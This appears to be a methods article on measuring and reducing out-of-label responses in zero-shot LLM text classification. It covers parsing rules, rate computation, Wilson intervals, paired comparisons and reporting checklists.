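# Output-format hallucinations in zero-shot LLM classification: defining, measuring and reducing responses that do not begin with an allowed label

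## How a language model classifies text, and how it can answer outside the labels

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce a plausible continuation of any text it receives. Researchers use such models for text classification, sorting posts, reviews or transcripts into categories they chose beforehand. In zero-shot classification, the model receives a written instruction and the text to sort, but no labelled examples and no training on the task. It replies in ordinary written language, and occasionally the reply contains none of the permitted categories. Some studies call such replies hallucinations and report their frequency as a hallucination rate.

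Suppose a researcher is classifying several thousand social media posts about an outbreak, including one that reads "Strange how the vaccine was ready before anybody had heard of the virus." The researcher sends the post to a model with the question "Does this post support a conspiracy theory?" and the instruction "Answer only Yes, No or Unclear." Those three words are the label set, the complete list of answers the prompt allows. A short piece of code, the parser, then applies a scoring rule to each response and records a label. The parser can easily label the response "Yes", but not "The post hints that somebody planned the outbreak", even though a human reader can see which label is closest. A response that the scoring rule cannot assign to any label is an out-of-label response.

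Published prompts look much like this one. In *Conspiracy Theories and Where to Find Them on TikTok*, Corso, Pierri and de Francisci Morales (2024) gave three small open models video transcripts and asked for a 1 if the transcript talked about a conspiracy theory and a 0 if it did not. Their basic prompt ended "Provide just your output, no justification." They preferred digits to words because a digit can be used directly as a label. This works only if the model writes a bare digit, and the instruction cannot guarantee that it will.

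### From the prompt to the first word

A language model can answer outside the allowed labels because it generates text one token at a time rather than choosing from a list of labels. A token is a word or part of a word. At every step, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens of thousands of tokens or more. A decoding rule picks one, the software adds it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. If the first token is "The", the tokens after it will continue a sentence that begins with "The".

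The simplest decoding rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The alternative is sampling, which draws a token at random but favours the more probable ones. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours them. At a low temperature, sampling nearly always picks the top candidates, and at a high one it picks less probable tokens more often. Temperature 0 is the same as greedy decoding. Corso and colleagues used it to make their results easier to reproduce, and it does remove the randomness from choosing a token. But "The" is still in the vocabulary, and if it is the most probable opening for a post, greedy decoding will produce it on every run.

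Kasa, Goel and colleagues (2024) state the problem formally in *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification*. Ordinary generation returns the word *w* with the highest probability *P*(*w* | text), where *w* ranges over the whole vocabulary *V*. Nothing in that expression restricts *w* to the label set *L*, so the returned word may not be in *L*. They fix this by comparing the probabilities of only the labels in *L* and taking the largest. Constrained decoding gets a similar effect by blocking disallowed tokens during generation. Kasa and colleagues trained their models on the task itself, but they still report that a 7-billion-parameter Llama model was prone to the problem when training examples were few, and a zero-shot model has no training examples for the task at all.

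The second most likely first token can be the start of a preamble instead of the other label. In *From Past Outbreaks to Future Threats*, Schlicht, Korenčić and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral, models from 2023 and 2024, whether posts about epidemics supported a conspiracy theory, YES or NO. For a few inputs, they printed the ten most likely first tokens with their log probabilities. For one post, these convert to about 94% for "YES", 5% for "Based" and 0.2% for "According". "The", "I" and "NO" were much less likely, with "NO" below 0.01%. "Based", the start of a preamble, was roughly 600 times more likely than "NO". Greedy decoding would always answer "YES" for this post, but sampling in proportion to these probabilities would start with "Based" about one time in nineteen.

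For most posts, the models favoured one first token more strongly than that. Averaged over all posts and prompt wordings, the top token held between 92% and 98% of the probability, depending on the model, the disease and the type of prompt. For the 1% of posts where this preference was weakest, the top token's share was about 50% to 60% or lower. These averages cover the top token whether or not it was a label, so they don't directly measure how often the models began with a label.

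In the same study, Schlicht and colleagues replaced the post with placeholders such as "N/A", which gave the model nothing to judge. In both of the examples they print, YES and NO were no longer among the ten most likely first tokens. One response began "I'm ready! Please", and its first token, "I", had a probability of 99%. In the other example, "To" had a probability of 27%, and "The" and "Please" had 21% each.

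They attribute this to instruction tuning. The developers of all three models had trained them further on examples of instructions and suitable responses. An older model without that training, such as the original GPT-3, tends to continue the pattern in its prompt, so it will usually supply a sentiment after a prompt ending in "Sentiment:". An instruction-tuned model is more likely to respond as an assistant would, by asking for the missing text. Instruction tuning is the reason that "Answer only Yes, No or Unclear" has much effect at all. It also seems to cause many of the competing openings, since assistants explain, ask questions and decline requests.

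### Why the prompt offers Unclear

Some posts do not have a clear answer. Schlicht and colleagues had three people label their posts, following instructions written by a social psychologist, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.58 and 0.64. The writer of one difficult post said the World Health Organization had declared monkeypox a global health crisis "just in time for the midterms". The annotators settled on the label conspiracy theory, but Schlicht and colleagues acknowledge that the post could also plausibly be read as legitimate political criticism. Other posts were too short or garbled for anyone to be sure what they meant.

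Agreement was lower still in *Evaluating AI capabilities in detecting conspiracy theories on YouTube* (La Rocca, Corso and Pierri, 2025), where two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.33 on 87 videos. The paper attributes this to a grey area that people interpret differently. The researchers chose these hard videos because their models disagreed about them, so agreement would probably be higher across YouTube as a whole.

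Both studies gave their models only two labels. Under such a prompt, a model that is uncertain about a post can only guess or write a sentence that breaks the format. A label for doubtful cases lets it express that uncertainty within the format. There is some evidence that this helps with accuracy. *MedHallu* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models can spot false medical answers, found that a "not sure" option improved precision, the share of a model's positive verdicts that are correct. That finding does not show whether the option also reduces broken formats.

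*MedHallu* describes its option as letting the model decline to answer, which makes it easy to confuse Unclear with a refusal. Unclear is one of the allowed labels, and a model that chooses it is indicating that the text does not settle the question. A refusal ("I can't help with assessing this content") gives no information about the post. Other responses neither refuse nor decide, such as a repeat of the question or a remark that the post is about vaccines. Both kinds of response are out-of-label. A researcher who counts them as Unclear will mistake the model's failure to give a label for ambiguity in the post, and so overstate how many posts are ambiguous.

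Responses that don't begin with an allowed label can also easily be counted under one. The parser in Schlicht and colleagues' study checked the first word of each response and recorded "no" whenever that word was neither "yes" nor "no", so it would have recorded a response that opened "Based on the text, yes" as "no".

### What "hallucination" means

In most writing about language models, a hallucination is false or unsupported content. *MedHalu* (2024), a study of answers to health questions that is separate from the similarly named benchmark, defines it as content that is factually incorrect and either nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, though it often looks plausible. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) builds a mathematical theory on the same idea. It defines the hallucination rate as the probability that a model outputs an error, meaning any response outside the set of valid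 ones. A model would be hallucinating in this sense if it explained its Yes by citing a leaked memo that the vaccine post never mentions.

Other authors use "hallucination" for an answer outside the permitted format. Kasa and colleagues call predicting a word that is not a label "the notorious hallucination problem". In *Hatevolution*, a study of hate speech detection, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) apply the term whenever a model does not follow the instruction.

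Calling an out-of-label response a hallucination makes the most sense when the model invents a label. Classifiers that came before generative models had one output per label and could not return anything else, so a category that nobody offered looks like something the model made up. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Recognizers for Activities of Daily Living* (Civitarese, Fiori and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo read descriptions of sensor activity in a home and chose one activity from a list. In rare cases, at temperature 0 and despite the instructions, it returned "preparing midnight snack" where the list said "snacking". That is an invention of a sort, though a sensible one. The term fits poorly for a refusal, or for "Based on the post, Yes", because neither response states anything false.

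A more practical objection is that "hallucination rate" already has other meanings, some of them within classification. *BEACON* (2025), on analysing cybercrime reports, defines it as 1 minus precision, so every wrongly assigned label is a hallucination. Fine-tuning cut that rate from about 36% to 14%. *SEER* (2025) asks models to copy out the passages of a text that express an emotion, and its hallucination rate is the share of those passages that do not occur in the text. Under *BEACON*'s definition, a plain "Yes" to a harmless post is a hallucination and "Based on the post, No" is not, whereas a format rule gives the opposite results. A reader who sees a rate of 10% in an abstract therefore cannot tell which kind of error it measures.

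Research on hallucination needs another term for format failures, because using one word for both would make its results hard to interpret. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) asks models which of two sentences contains a hallucination, in the ordinary sense, and calls any response that picks neither label an "invalid output". Models in the Mixtral family tended to claim that both sentences contained one or that neither did. EuroLLM models sometimes translated or paraphrased the source sentence instead of choosing. Di Bonaventura and colleagues also use "non-response", which is fairly neutral but suggests that the model wrote nothing, when the usual problem is too much text. "Out-of-label response" describes the failure without implying anything about truth. The phrase "hallucination rate" is harder to avoid, because published comparisons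 use it. In the format sense, it means the number of out-of-label responses divided by the number of all responses.

### Following the format and being right

A low rate of output-format hallucinations does not show that a model classifies well. In Schlicht and colleagues' study, a post could be recorded as a conspiracy theory only if the response began with "yes", so every positive verdict came from a correctly formatted response. Yet with a short prompt, only 24% of GPT-4o's positive verdicts on the Ebola posts matched the annotators' labels. A longer prompt that defined what supporting a conspiracy theory means raised the figure to 50%.

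Di Bonaventura and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They tested models on 341 pairs of sentences, where one sentence in each pair had a word replaced by a newly coined one, and counted a hallucination when the model followed the instruction on the original sentence but not on the altered one. GPT-4o and mT0-large, an older open model, both had a hallucination rate of 0%, but their macro F1 scores, which average performance over the labels and reach 1 for a perfect classifier, were 0.66 and 0.34. FLAN-Alpaca-large had a hallucination rate of nearly 11% and a macro F1 of 0.56, well above mT0-large's. The hallucination count leaves out pairs where the model broke the format on both sentences, so a model that scored 0% may still have broken the format.

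If experts agree that the vaccine post supports a conspiracy theory, responses that make a judgement fall into the four cells below. The hallucination rate counts the responses in the bottom row, plus refusals, which make no judgement. Moving a response from the bottom row to the top makes it usable but doesn't change whether its judgement is right.

| | Judgement right | Judgement wrong |
|---|---|---|
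| **Format kept** | "Yes" | "No" |
| **Format broken** | "The post hints that somebody planned the outbreak." | "This is a harmless remark about how quickly vaccines arrive." |

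## Deciding which responses count, and computing the rate

To count format failures, a researcher needs a rule that code can apply to every response in the same way. The prefix rule accepts a response only if it begins with an allowed label. Applying it takes three steps:

1. Normalise the response by converting it to lower case and removing spaces, punctuation and formatting marks from both ends. "Yes." becomes "yes", and `**No**`, where the asterisks are a common way of marking bold type, becomes "no".
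2. Check whether the normalised text begins with "yes", "no" or "unclear", followed by a word boundary. A word boundary is the end of the text or any character other than a letter or digit.
3. Set *v* = 0 if it does and *v* = 1 if it does not.

The hallucination rate for *N* responses is the mean of *v*:

rate = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *N*

If 12 of 1,000 responses have *v* = 1, the rate is 1.2%. Other formulas based on the same indicator can give very different numbers. Di Bonaventura and colleagues used a paired count that skips pairs where the model broke the format both times. DeepSeek LLM-7b scored only 1.17% on this count, although they note that the model has high hallucination rates overall.

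Without the word boundary, a prefix match records "Not enough information" and "Nothing in the post settles this" as No, although both are closer to Unclear. This is worse than rejecting them, because rejected responses are counted in the rate, while a mistaken No can't be distinguished from a genuine one in the recorded labels. The boundary doesn't prevent every such error. "No one could tell from this post" is still recorded as No because it begins with the complete word "no".

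Splitting the response at spaces instead can cause a different error. The first-word rule that Schlicht and colleagues used strips punctuation only from the start and end of the whole response. As described, it leaves the comma in "Yes, it does" and records "no" because "yes," matches neither label.

### Other rules, and what they do to the rate

Exact match is stricter than the prefix rule. It accepts a response only if the normalised response is identical to a label, so "Yes, because the writer hints at a plot" fails. Without normalising, even "Yes." fails because of the full stop.

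A label search is more lenient: it looks for a label anywhere in the response, as a whole word, and usually takes the first one it finds. This recovers "Answer: Yes", but "no" is so common in English that the search also finds it in sentences that don't answer anything. Similar errors occur with multiple-choice letters. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audits the code behind eight cybersecurity benchmarks. On one of them, the model Primus-Merged wrote explanations instead of letters, and the code took the first answer letter in the explanation. The model's score ended up 48 percentage points away from those of comparable models. Taking the last label instead of the first helps when a model reasons before it answers, but it counts "Yes, there is no doubt" as No.

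Some researchers write lists of strings by hand. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a list of five patterns that the code tries in order, including "the answer is" followed by a letter. If none matches, the code takes the last letter that follows the word "answer" or "correct". A list can also pick out failures. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) estimates how often models refuse by searching for seven phrases, among them "don't know", "cannot" and "unable". This gives a reasonable rough count of refusals but misses every other kind of format failure. It also wrongly flags answers such as "No, the writer cannot be serious", and it can miss "can't" if the output has a curly apostrophe and the list has a straight one.

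Synonym mapping counts certain other words as labels. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, asked models to rate their knowledge of a bacterial species as Limited, Moderate, Extensive or NA. Their code converted "minimal", "medium" and "high" into the first three labels. Those conversions are fairly safe. Under a Yes, No or Unclear prompt, "Not enough information" can reasonably count as Unclear, but "Possibly" is much harder to assign. Each entry in the map is the researcher's interpretation of a response, so researchers should fix the list before they see how it changes the results.

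The table applies these rules to ten invented responses. "Out" marks an out-of-label response. The refusal list contains the seven phrases above and assigns no labels, so "kept" means only that the response matched none of them. The synonym column uses the prefix rule and also accepts "not enough information" as Unclear.

| Response | Exact match | Prefix rule | Bare prefix | Label search | Refusal list | Prefix rule with synonyms |
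|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | kept | Yes |
| `**No**` | No | No | No | No | kept | No |
| "Answer: Yes" | out | out | out | Yes | kept | out |
| "Not enough information" | out | out | No | out | kept | Unclear |
| "Yes and no" | out | Yes | Yes | Yes | kept | Yes |
| "The post is hateful, so yes" | out | out | out | Yes | kept | out |
| "Unclear, but probably yes" | out | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | kept | Unclear |
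| "I can't help with assessing this content." | out | out | out | out | out | out |
| (empty string) | out | out | out | out | kept | out |
| "The post names no culprit but hints at a plot. Yes" | out | out | out | No | kept | out |
| **Hallucination rate** | 80% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 50% |

The rate for the same responses ranges from 10% to 80%, depending on the parser. The bare prefix and the synonym map both give 50% but assign different labels to "Not enough information", so two parsers can have the same rate and still produce different data. The label search has one of the lowest rates partly because it accepts the last response and records the wrong label for it.

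These ten responses are deliberately awkward, and most real responses are plain labels, but the choice of rule can still change the rate severalfold. Suppose a model returns 900 plain labels, 70 responses of the form "Answer: Yes", 18 that read "Not enough information" and 12 refusals. The prefix rule gives a rate of 10%, a label search gives 3%, and adding the synonym map to the label search gives 1.2%.

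Effects of this size occur in practice. RedSage-Bench, one of the benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, reports three scores for the same answers, with none marked as the main score. Primus-Merged scored 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match. These are accuracy scores, not hallucination rates, but the whole gap comes from the matching rule.

The best rule depends on what the rate is for. Exact match is the closest test of whether a model follows the instruction "Answer only Yes, No or Unclear", while a lenient rule gives a better idea of how many posts will end up without a label. The prefix rule is a sensible default between the two because it is short, easy to reproduce and rarely requires interpretation. A lenient rate is easy to report beside it, since the code can apply both rules to the same stored responses. In the invented example, readers could see from the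 two rates, 10% and 1.2%, that most of the failures contain an answer that a better parser could recover.

The prefix rule still wrongly records "Yes and no" as Yes. In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) define valid answers more carefully: a response with more than one candidate answer has no valid answer, unless the model reasons first and then gives a single answer at the end. People can apply that definition consistently, but it is hard to write as a simple pattern because code can't easily tell the "no" in "Yes and no" from the "no" in "Yes, no doubt about it". Yu and colleagues trained a language model to extract the answer instead.

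### Failed calls, cut-off responses and unreadable output

Researchers often query models over the internet, and some requests fail because the connection times out or the provider rejects them. In these transport errors, the model generates no response to score. If the code saves the error message as the model's answer, the parser will normally reject it, which raises the hallucination rate.

Scoring code can even count an error message as a correct answer. Berriche and colleagues found that the code running the SecEval benchmark limited each answer to 5 tokens, while the service hosting GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The code scored the error messages anyway, and GPT-5.4 got 0.3% because letters in those messages happened to match correct answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

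Truncation is different because the model starts to answer and the software cuts it off. This happens when the response reaches its token limit or contains a stop sequence, a string that ends generation. RedSage-Bench used a line break as its stop sequence. Qwen3.6 writes some reasoning before it answers, and the first line break came during that reasoning, which left an empty answer. Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, allowed enough tokens for the reasoning to finish and deleted the reasoning before looking for the answer. The model's score rose by 85.9 percentage points. Under the prefix rule, each of those empty answers would have had *v* = 1, which correctly records that no label arrived but does not measure the model's ability to follow the format.

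Any model that outputs its reasoning needs similar treatment. If the parser receives the reasoning and the answer as one text, the prefix rule will reject nearly every response. When the software marks where the reasoning ends, the parser should remove the reasoning before normalising.

Münch and colleagues recorded these kinds of failure separately when they gave 57 models the names of 200 bacterial species that do not exist. Their code marked an empty or unparsable response as "no_result" and a transport error as "inference_failed". Together, the two categories made up 38 of 11,399 results, or 0.3%. The main text combines them, so readers can't tell from it how many of the 38 were failures by the models. Their "hallucination rate" is instead the share of invented species for which a model claimed at least limited knowledge, which was 33.6% across all the models.

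Their software could also retry malformed responses, which changes what the rate measures. Repeating a request after a transport error is harmless, but repeating one because the response had no label replaces the failure that the rate is supposed to count. If a model breaks the format on 10% of attempts, independently each time, it would appear to break it on only 1% after one retry. The rate should therefore use the model's first completed response, even if the researcher uses a retry to fill in the label.

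When output has more structure than a single word, it is also useful to separate responses that cannot be parsed from those that parse but use an undefined label. In *GoLLIE*, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023) had a model mark names and events in a text by writing Python code, in which every label was a class defined in the prompt. Running the code produced the list of annotations. Unparseable output, in this case invalid Python, often points to truncation or a formatting slip, while an undefined label means that the model went outside the label set. To prevent undefined labels, Sainz and colleagues removed random classes from the training prompts so that the model would learn to use only the labels it was given, which they expected to reduce hallucinations. The distinction also applies when a prompt asks for a small record such as `{"label": "Yes"}`. A missing bracket and the label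 "Probably" are both out-of-label, but they need different repairs.

The choice of denominator follows from these distinctions. Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 requests, 40 time out, and 12 of the remaining 960 responses are out-of-label. The rate is 12 of 960, or 1.25%. Counting the timeouts as format failures would wrongly raise it to 5.2%. Deleting unparseable responses before computing anything is the opposite mistake, because it guarantees a hallucination rate of 0% and can distort accuracy. On one task that Berriche and colleagues examined, Gemma-4 gave only two parseable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The benchmark's formula excluded the other 998, which gave an accuracy of 100%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%.

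### Checking the parser by hand

A parser can make two kinds of mistake. In a false accept, it records a label that a careful reader would not, such as Yes for "Yes and no". In a false reject, it marks a response as out-of-label even though a reader can identify the label, as in "The post is hateful, so yes". False accepts put wrong labels in the data and usually lower the hallucination rate, while false rejects raise it.

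Mistakes of this kind are common even in widely used software. Yu and colleagues collected 4,482 responses to tasks that their own extraction model had not seen in training, and had people label the answer in each one over two rounds. They then tested the regular expressions (text patterns) that three evaluation packages use to extract answers. For classification tasks such as sentiment and topic, LM Eval Harness extracted the right answer 83.8% of the time. The prompts did not tell the models how to phrase the final answer, so a parser for a strict Yes, No or Unclear prompt should do better.

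The same experiment shows why a check on accuracy can miss a bad parser. LM Eval Harness correctly marked 97.5% of classification responses as right or wrong, but extracted the answer correctly from only 83.8%, probably because a parser can misread a wrong answer and still mark it wrong. That is good enough for a benchmark, where only the score matters, but a researcher labelling posts needs the label itself, so 83.8% is the relevant figure.

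A low rate of parsing failures does not prove that the parser works. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end their answers with "Final answer:" and compared regular expressions with a more flexible judge, which agreed with 97.5% of 3,212 human annotations. On multiple-choice questions, regular expressions understated the accuracy of Qwen-3 32B by 23.8 percentage points. Only 0.5 of those points came from responses that the code could not parse, and the other 23.3 came from responses that it parsed but failed to match with the right option.

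A hand check therefore has to cover accepted responses as well as rejected ones. A simple random sample of all responses is inefficient, because at a rejection rate of 1.2% a sample of 200 would contain only two or three rejections. A better approach is to read every rejected response, or several hundred if there are more, and a separate random sample of the accepted ones. That sample should include enough responses with each label, since some errors, such as accepting "No one could tell" as No, affect only one label. The readers should see each response without the parser's decision and record Yes, No, Unclear or no label. If two people do this independently, their disagreements will show which responses are ambiguous to humans.

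In the invented example, the prefix rule rejected 100 of 1,000 responses. Suppose the readers find a clear label in 70 of those 100, and no usable label in 3 of 300 randomly chosen accepted responses. Scaled up to all 900 accepted responses, those 3 become about 9. The readers' estimate of the number with no usable label is then 30 + 9 = 39, or 3.9%, compared with the parser's 10%. The 9 is rough because, with a sample of 300, the true number among accepted responses could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 26. A larger sample of accepted responses would therefore improve the estimate more than rereading the rejected ones.

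*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports such a check, a manual review of 500 responses chosen to cover different tasks and model families. The parser extracted an answer from 98.7% and had a false positive rate of 0.9%. The failures included contradictory answers, answers buried in thousands of tokens and endlessly repeated characters. These seem to be the models' failures rather than the parser's.

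Another approach is to improve the parser and see how much the results change. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes doing this for Korean, where models ranked differently than they did in English and poor answer extraction was a possible cause. The improved parser recovered answers that lacked the required box. The responses it still could not read contained no valid answer. They were empty, repeated the answer choices or gave irrelevant explanations. The paper concludes that extraction errors probably did not drive the ranking changes. Anyone who adjusts a parser this way should test the final version on responses that were not used in the adjustment, because fixing known failures does not show that the parser works on new responses.

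A second language model can also extract the answers. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* reports using GPT-4o mini, with the pattern list as a fallback. A model's extractions need checking by hand as much as a pattern's do. In Yu and colleagues' test, GPT-4 extracted the right answer from only 67.1% of the classification responses, fewer than the regular expressions did, while two models they had trained for the task reached 92.8% and 95.4%. GPT-4 is old, and current models are probably better at this. Any model used this way needs a "no valid answer" option in its instructions, or it will have to choose a label for a refusal.

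### How precise the rate is

The rate in a sample of posts estimates the model's rate on all similar posts. A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in that estimate. If a researcher drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The standard textbook interval, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), where *p* is the observed rate, works badly for rare events. When no response fails, *p* and the margin are both 0, which implies that the model can never break the format. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items, shows this failure in simulations and recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several methods for yes-or-no outcomes. The Wilson interval and the Jeffreys interval,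 which is Bayesian, scored best on a measure that rewards narrow intervals and penalises those that miss the true value.

With *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the Wilson interval are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*N* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + *z*²/4*N*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*N*)

For 12 out-of-label responses in 1,000, *p* is 0.012. The Wilson interval is centered at 1.39% with a margin of 0.70 points, so it runs from about 0.7% to 2.1%. It extends further above 1.2% than below it, as it should, because a rate can't fall below zero. The textbook formula gives 0.5% to 1.9%. With 3 failures in 250 responses, the rate would still be 1.2%, but the Wilson interval would be 0.4% to 3.5%, too wide to distinguish a very reliable model from a mediocre one.

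A result of zero failures also leaves the true rate uncertain. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 responses would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 0 of 300 is still compatible with a rate of about 1%, and the upper end of the Wilson interval is 1.3%. In general, after *N* responses without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*N*. To show that a model breaks the format less than once in a thousand responses, a researcher needs about 3,000 responses with no failures.

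These calculations assume that the responses are independent. Five runs on each of 200 posts produce 1,000 responses, but they contain much less information than single responses to 1,000 different posts, because a post that gets a refusal once will probably get one again. Under greedy decoding, the five runs may be identical. The interval also accounts only for variation in which posts were sampled, not for the choice of rule for counting responses. In the earlier example, changing the rule moved the rate from 10% to 1.2%, far outside any interval computed from 1,000 responses.

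### Comparing two models on the same texts

Suppose model A breaks the format on 30 of 1,000 posts and model B on 18 of the same 1,000. Their Wilson intervals are 2.1% to 4.3% and 1.1% to 2.8%. These overlap, and a reader might conclude that the difference could easily be chance. But separate intervals ignore the fact that both models answered the same posts. What matters is how many posts only one of the models failed on:

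| | Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Neither fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures mostly shared | 16 | 14 | 2 | 968 |
| Failures mostly separate | 3 | 27 | 15 | 955 |

Both rows give failure rates of 3.0% and 1.8%. McNemar's test uses only the posts on which exactly one model fails, because the others don't help show which model is better at keeping to the format. If the models were equally prone to failure, each would be equally likely to be the one that failed on any of these posts. A split at least as uneven as the top row's 14 to 2 would then happen about 0.4% of the time, so that row is good evidence that B is more reliable. A split at least as uneven as the bottom row's 27 to 15 would happen about 9% of the time, so that row is weak evidence.

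A paired bootstrap gives an interval for the difference between the two models' rates. The code draws 1,000 posts at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and keeps both models' responses to each post it draws. It computes the difference between the two rates, then repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. For the top row, it would run from roughly 0.4 to 2.0 percentage points, and for the bottom row it would just reach zero. The method also works with several runs per post, provided that the code keeps all of a post's runs together when it draws that post. Berriche and colleagues used 5,000 paired samples to check whether their changes to the benchmarks' code really altered the ranking of the models. Every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples.

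None of this corrects for a parser that suits one model better than another. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a multilingual model, notes that models tend to format their answers differently, for example in bold, in italics or inside a box. On one benchmark, regular expressions ranked Gemma-3-27B above Qwen-3-32B, but human readers ranked them the other way round. A larger sample would only have made the wrong ranking look more certain. The hand check should therefore cover each model separately, and a comparison is most convincing when the models rank in the same order under both a strict and a lenient rule.

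### What to report with the rate

A paper should first define "hallucination", because usage varies. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that only 35% of recent papers on the subject define it as a confident incorrect response. Even a paper that defines the term carefully may omit settings that affect the reported rate. Berriche and colleagues recorded nine settings for each of their eight benchmarks and could not reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation alone. Sometimes the documentation contradicts the code. One benchmark's paper specified sampling at temperature 1.0, but the released program effectively used greedy decoding. For one model, switching between the two changed whether the answer counted as correct on 274 of 500 questions, largely because it changed how well the model followed the format.

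For a hallucination rate in classification, a reader needs:

- the exact version of the model, how the researcher accessed it and the dates of the run
- the complete prompt, including any separate system instructions, and the label set
- the temperature and other decoding settings, the token limit, any stop sequences, and whether the software constrained the output or the model reasoned first
- the normalising steps and the scoring rule, preferably as the code itself, with any synonyms it accepts
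- the number of texts, requests, transport errors, retries, truncated responses and out-of-label responses, and which of these are in the denominator
- the confidence interval and the results of the hand check.

The raw responses are also worth publishing if the texts can be shared. Another researcher can then apply a different rule without paying to rerun the model, which may no longer be available. The main result fits in a few lines, for example: "Of 1,000 requests, 3 failed after two retries. Of the 997 responses, 12 did not begin with Yes, No or Unclear after normalising (1.2%, 95% Wilson interval 0.7% to 2.1%). None was truncated, and 5 of the 12 contained a label later in the text."

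## How often models of different families break the format

The limited published evidence suggests that most instruction-tuned models break a short label format on less than about 1% of texts, some small models on several percent, and an occasional model on nearly all of them. These figures come from similar tasks, because no published rate seems to exist for Yes, No or Unclear labels scored with the prefix rule.

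Rates of format errors are scarce partly because many researchers don't check the model's output closely. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reviewed 93 papers that tested language models as annotators for social science or gave advice on using them. Of the 85 that recommended the practice, 48 disregarded validation. GPT models appeared in over 80% of the studies, and open models such as Llama and Qwen appeared less often, which also makes families harder to compare.

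The study by Schlicht and colleagues is the closest to the vaccine-post example, but it used only two labels, YES and NO, and doesn't report an out-of-label rate. Its accuracy figures still put an upper limit on that rate for some posts.

### Size within a family

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested three families of open models in several sizes on the same hate speech task. Their zero-shot prompt used wording from a 2023 study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues. FLAN-T5 and mT0 are instruction-tuned models from 2022, and FLAN-Alpaca is FLAN-T5 trained further on machine-written instructions and answers. The table shows the share of the 341 sentence pairs in which each model broke the format only on the altered sentence, with the approximate number of pairs in brackets.

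| Family | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 2.06% (7) | 0% | 0.88% (3) | 0.88% (3) |
| FLAN-Alpaca | not tested | 3.82% (13) | 10.88% (37) | 0% |
| mT0 | 4.41% (15) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure is therefore a minimum for the model's failure rate on the altered sentences.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that larger models hallucinate less. The largest model in each family does have a lower failure rate than the smallest, but the rate doesn't fall steadily with size. FLAN-Alpaca-large failed almost three times as often as the smaller base model, and the 95% Wilson interval for its 37 failures runs from 8.0% to 14.6%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Chance could explain the differences among the three larger FLAN-T5 models, which amount to only three pairs. If two equally reliable models differed on exactly three pairs, the same model would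 fail on all three a quarter of the time. The benefit of size is clearest for mT0, where only the smallest model had any failures by this measure.

Small models can also keep to a format almost perfectly. Münch and colleagues asked 57 models about 200 invented bacterial species. Llama 3.2 3B did worst, correctly answering NA for 8% of the species and claiming some knowledge of 92%. These shares add up to 100%, so even allowing for rounding, at most one or two of its responses lacked a label.

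A larger model chosen to reduce format failures will also tend to give more useful labels, but those labels still need checking. Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models, collecting 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than another's, and compared each conclusion with the one the reference labels supported. Models with about 1 billion parameters led to the wrong conclusion about half the time, and models with 70 billion or more did so 31% of the time. The risk also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology and framing with some models.

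### Differences between families

Further training may explain some of the differences between families. At the "large" size, FLAN-Alpaca failed on about 37 pairs and FLAN-T5 on about 3, although the two have the same architecture and the same earlier training. FLAN-Alpaca's extra training on instructions and answers may have made it more likely to write a sentence when the prompt asked for a label. But the effect is not consistent, because at the XL size FLAN-Alpaca had no failures and FLAN-T5 had 3. Both families were also trained on toxicity data, so their results are not strictly zero-shot. mT0 was not trained on toxicity data, and it had no failures from the base size upwards.

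On the same pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo had about three failures and GPT-4o had none. DeepSeek LLM-7B broke the format on roughly 98% of all sentences, even though its paired count was low.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also tested fixed-category classifiers, which can't break the format. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, had the highest macro F1 of all the systems on the sentence pairs (0.71), while a group of classifiers called TimeLMs had one of the lowest (0.29).

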